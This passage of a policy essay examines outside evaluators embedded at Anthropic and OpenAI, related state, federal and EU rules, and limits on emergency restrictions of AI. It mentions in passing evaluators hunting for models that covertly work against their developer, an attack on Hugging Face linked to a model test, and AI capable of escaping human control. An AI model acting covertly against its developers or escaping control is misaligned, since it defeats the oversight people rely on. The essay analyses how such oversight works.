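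Citizens' panels avoid some of the bias, since organisers can choose members largely by lot. In 2019 and 2020, a panel of 150 French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron, who had promised to pass them on "without a filter", immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened others. A panel has more influence when the body that appoints it intends to follow its advice, as the city of Cambridge found with recombinant DNA. A panel also depends on the experts who brief it, so the people who choose those experts can still influence the result.

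The September letter's signatories asked for something similar to recorded dissent. They wanted each AI company to use several evaluators and let them publicly state their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This matters because so few groups evaluate AI companies. METR has investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic, so any blind spot it has will affect its reports on both.

### Evaluators inside the companies

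Researchers were calling for outside assessment well before the attack on Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, called for it in January. After the attack, AI companies promised to allow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

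In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous to evaluators than they had promised to be. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

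Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have office space, company computers, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a removal.

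Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is on that level for now. Anthropic told Reuters it wants to approve a new evaluator's reports while the two sides get to know each other. Requiring approval is understandable where trade secrets are involved, but readers of a favourable report from such an evaluator cannot know whether there was an unfavourable draft.

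On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms vary considerably.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
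- **METR** can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

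Critics said this fell well short of the access employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses whom they may interview. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

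Both the praise and the complaints seem fair. OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily, and the groups may well find problems its staff have missed. But Anthropic has given METR considerably more access than OpenAI has given anyone, which shows a company can offer more and still keep its secrets.

These evaluators assess whether a model is safe, not whether a company had good grounds for refusing to sell it or treated would-be customers fairly. Anthropic restricted other people when it chose who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same when it chose who could use Astra's full cyber functions. Neither company has asked an outsider to review how it uses its power to restrict access.

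### What the laws and the accord require

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for an outside auditor, but because it is voluntary, a company can meet that call with a narrow assessment or leave the accord.

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo audits. Unlike a pledge, the law prevents developers from cancelling an audit when the findings become awkward. But a state law cannot bind federal officials, so it would not prevent another order like the one in June.

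Two California bills deal with the auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Developers could have chosen their certifier, so certifiers would have had a reason to compete by being lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn a licence, but perhaps only after a lenient certificate had led to harm. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have addressed the capture of auditors more directly, by making AI auditors register with the state and giving people a way to report their misconduct.

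The European Union's AI Act gives officials the most power and places the clearest limits on them. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint independent experts to test them, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that the Commission has put in the highest risk class can ask it to reconsider after six months.

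The Act's own review is less reassuring. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to evaluate its AI Office by August 2028, including whether the office has enough powers and resources. That instruction doesn't require the Commission to consider whether the office has too many powers, and the Commission would be judging one of its own departments.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves out | Does it limit those who restrict? |
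|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Developers that have promised nothing | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | All other developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Federal officials | Not the federal government |
| California SB 813, early version | Certifiers, and developers that want a certificate | Developers that don't want one | Partly: certifiers could lose their licence |
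| California AB 1405, 2025 text | Auditors | Developers that nobody audits | Partly: people could report auditors |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Military uses, and research before a model goes on the market | Yes: hearings and courts |

The Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market generally covers tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

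In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models. All five requirements would bind developers, whereas in June Anthropic had asked for a statutory process that would bind officials too. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override the states' AI laws. Keeping state laws would preserve some rival sources of authority, but companies would have more rules to follow.

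### When there is no time

Most of the safeguards don require officials facing an attack to wait for a hearing. Ackerman would let the executive act alone for about a week, and an expiry date, an appeal, compensation and later disclosure all take effect after the first order. In June, an official bound by these safeguards could still have switched off Fable on the first day, but by the second week the government would have had to show its evidence to a judge and ask Congress for a vote.

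Some safeguards must be in place before they are needed, because it takes time to agree on a trigger, get judges security clearance for secret work and recruit a balanced panel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's argument that companies should set standards voluntarily until laws are passed, because legislation is slow and AI is advancing quickly. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. If he is right, voluntary standards are better than nothing, but they let the industry write its own rules, and lawmakers may enact a standard with little scrutiny because every company already follows it.

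The objection is more serious for safeguards that end a restriction automatically. Under Ackerman's schedule, 21 of 100 senators could eventually end an emergency measure that was still preventing a disaster. He designed it for terrorism, where a society can survive the next attack and restore the powers. If a government let a restriction lapse on an AI model capable of escaping human control, it might not get the chance to restore it. The legislature could avoid this by passing the measure as an ordinary law, which needs only a normal majority. That is a good reason to apply the rising vote thresholds only to measures that bypass the legislature. But it also lets a majority make an abuse permanent, as critics say France did in 2017.

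### When the restrictor holds the evidence

All these safeguards depend on information that the body being restrained often controls. The bank supervisors whom Amodei mentions have legal power to see a bank's books, but AI evaluators have no such power. Even with this power, supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did not make it fix them in time, and it had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

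Access helps little without enough time. When researchers from METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent two days at OpenAI and later returned for four more. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

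Employees know where outside evaluators should look, but they may be afraid to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

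A court can force a company to hand over documents, but the outside assessors it invites can't. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state may learn things that OpenAI's chosen assessors never see. However, lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the harm has happened.

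It is harder to get information out of a government. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee emergency powers, because they have the strongest motive to look for abuses. A judge reviewing the National Security Agency's classified test of new AI models should also be able to order an outside laboratory with security-cleared staff to repeat it. Otherwise, the judge would mostly be trusting the agency's own result.

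The law can also penalize withholding evidence. If officials refused to show their evidence to a judge with security clearance, the restriction would end. If a developer refused to show its evidence to an evaluator, a regulator would treat its safety claim as unproven. Both rules fail when no outsider suspects that the evidence exists, so insiders must be able to report it safely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects employees who assess dangers at AI companies when they report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not when they report it to an outside evaluator.
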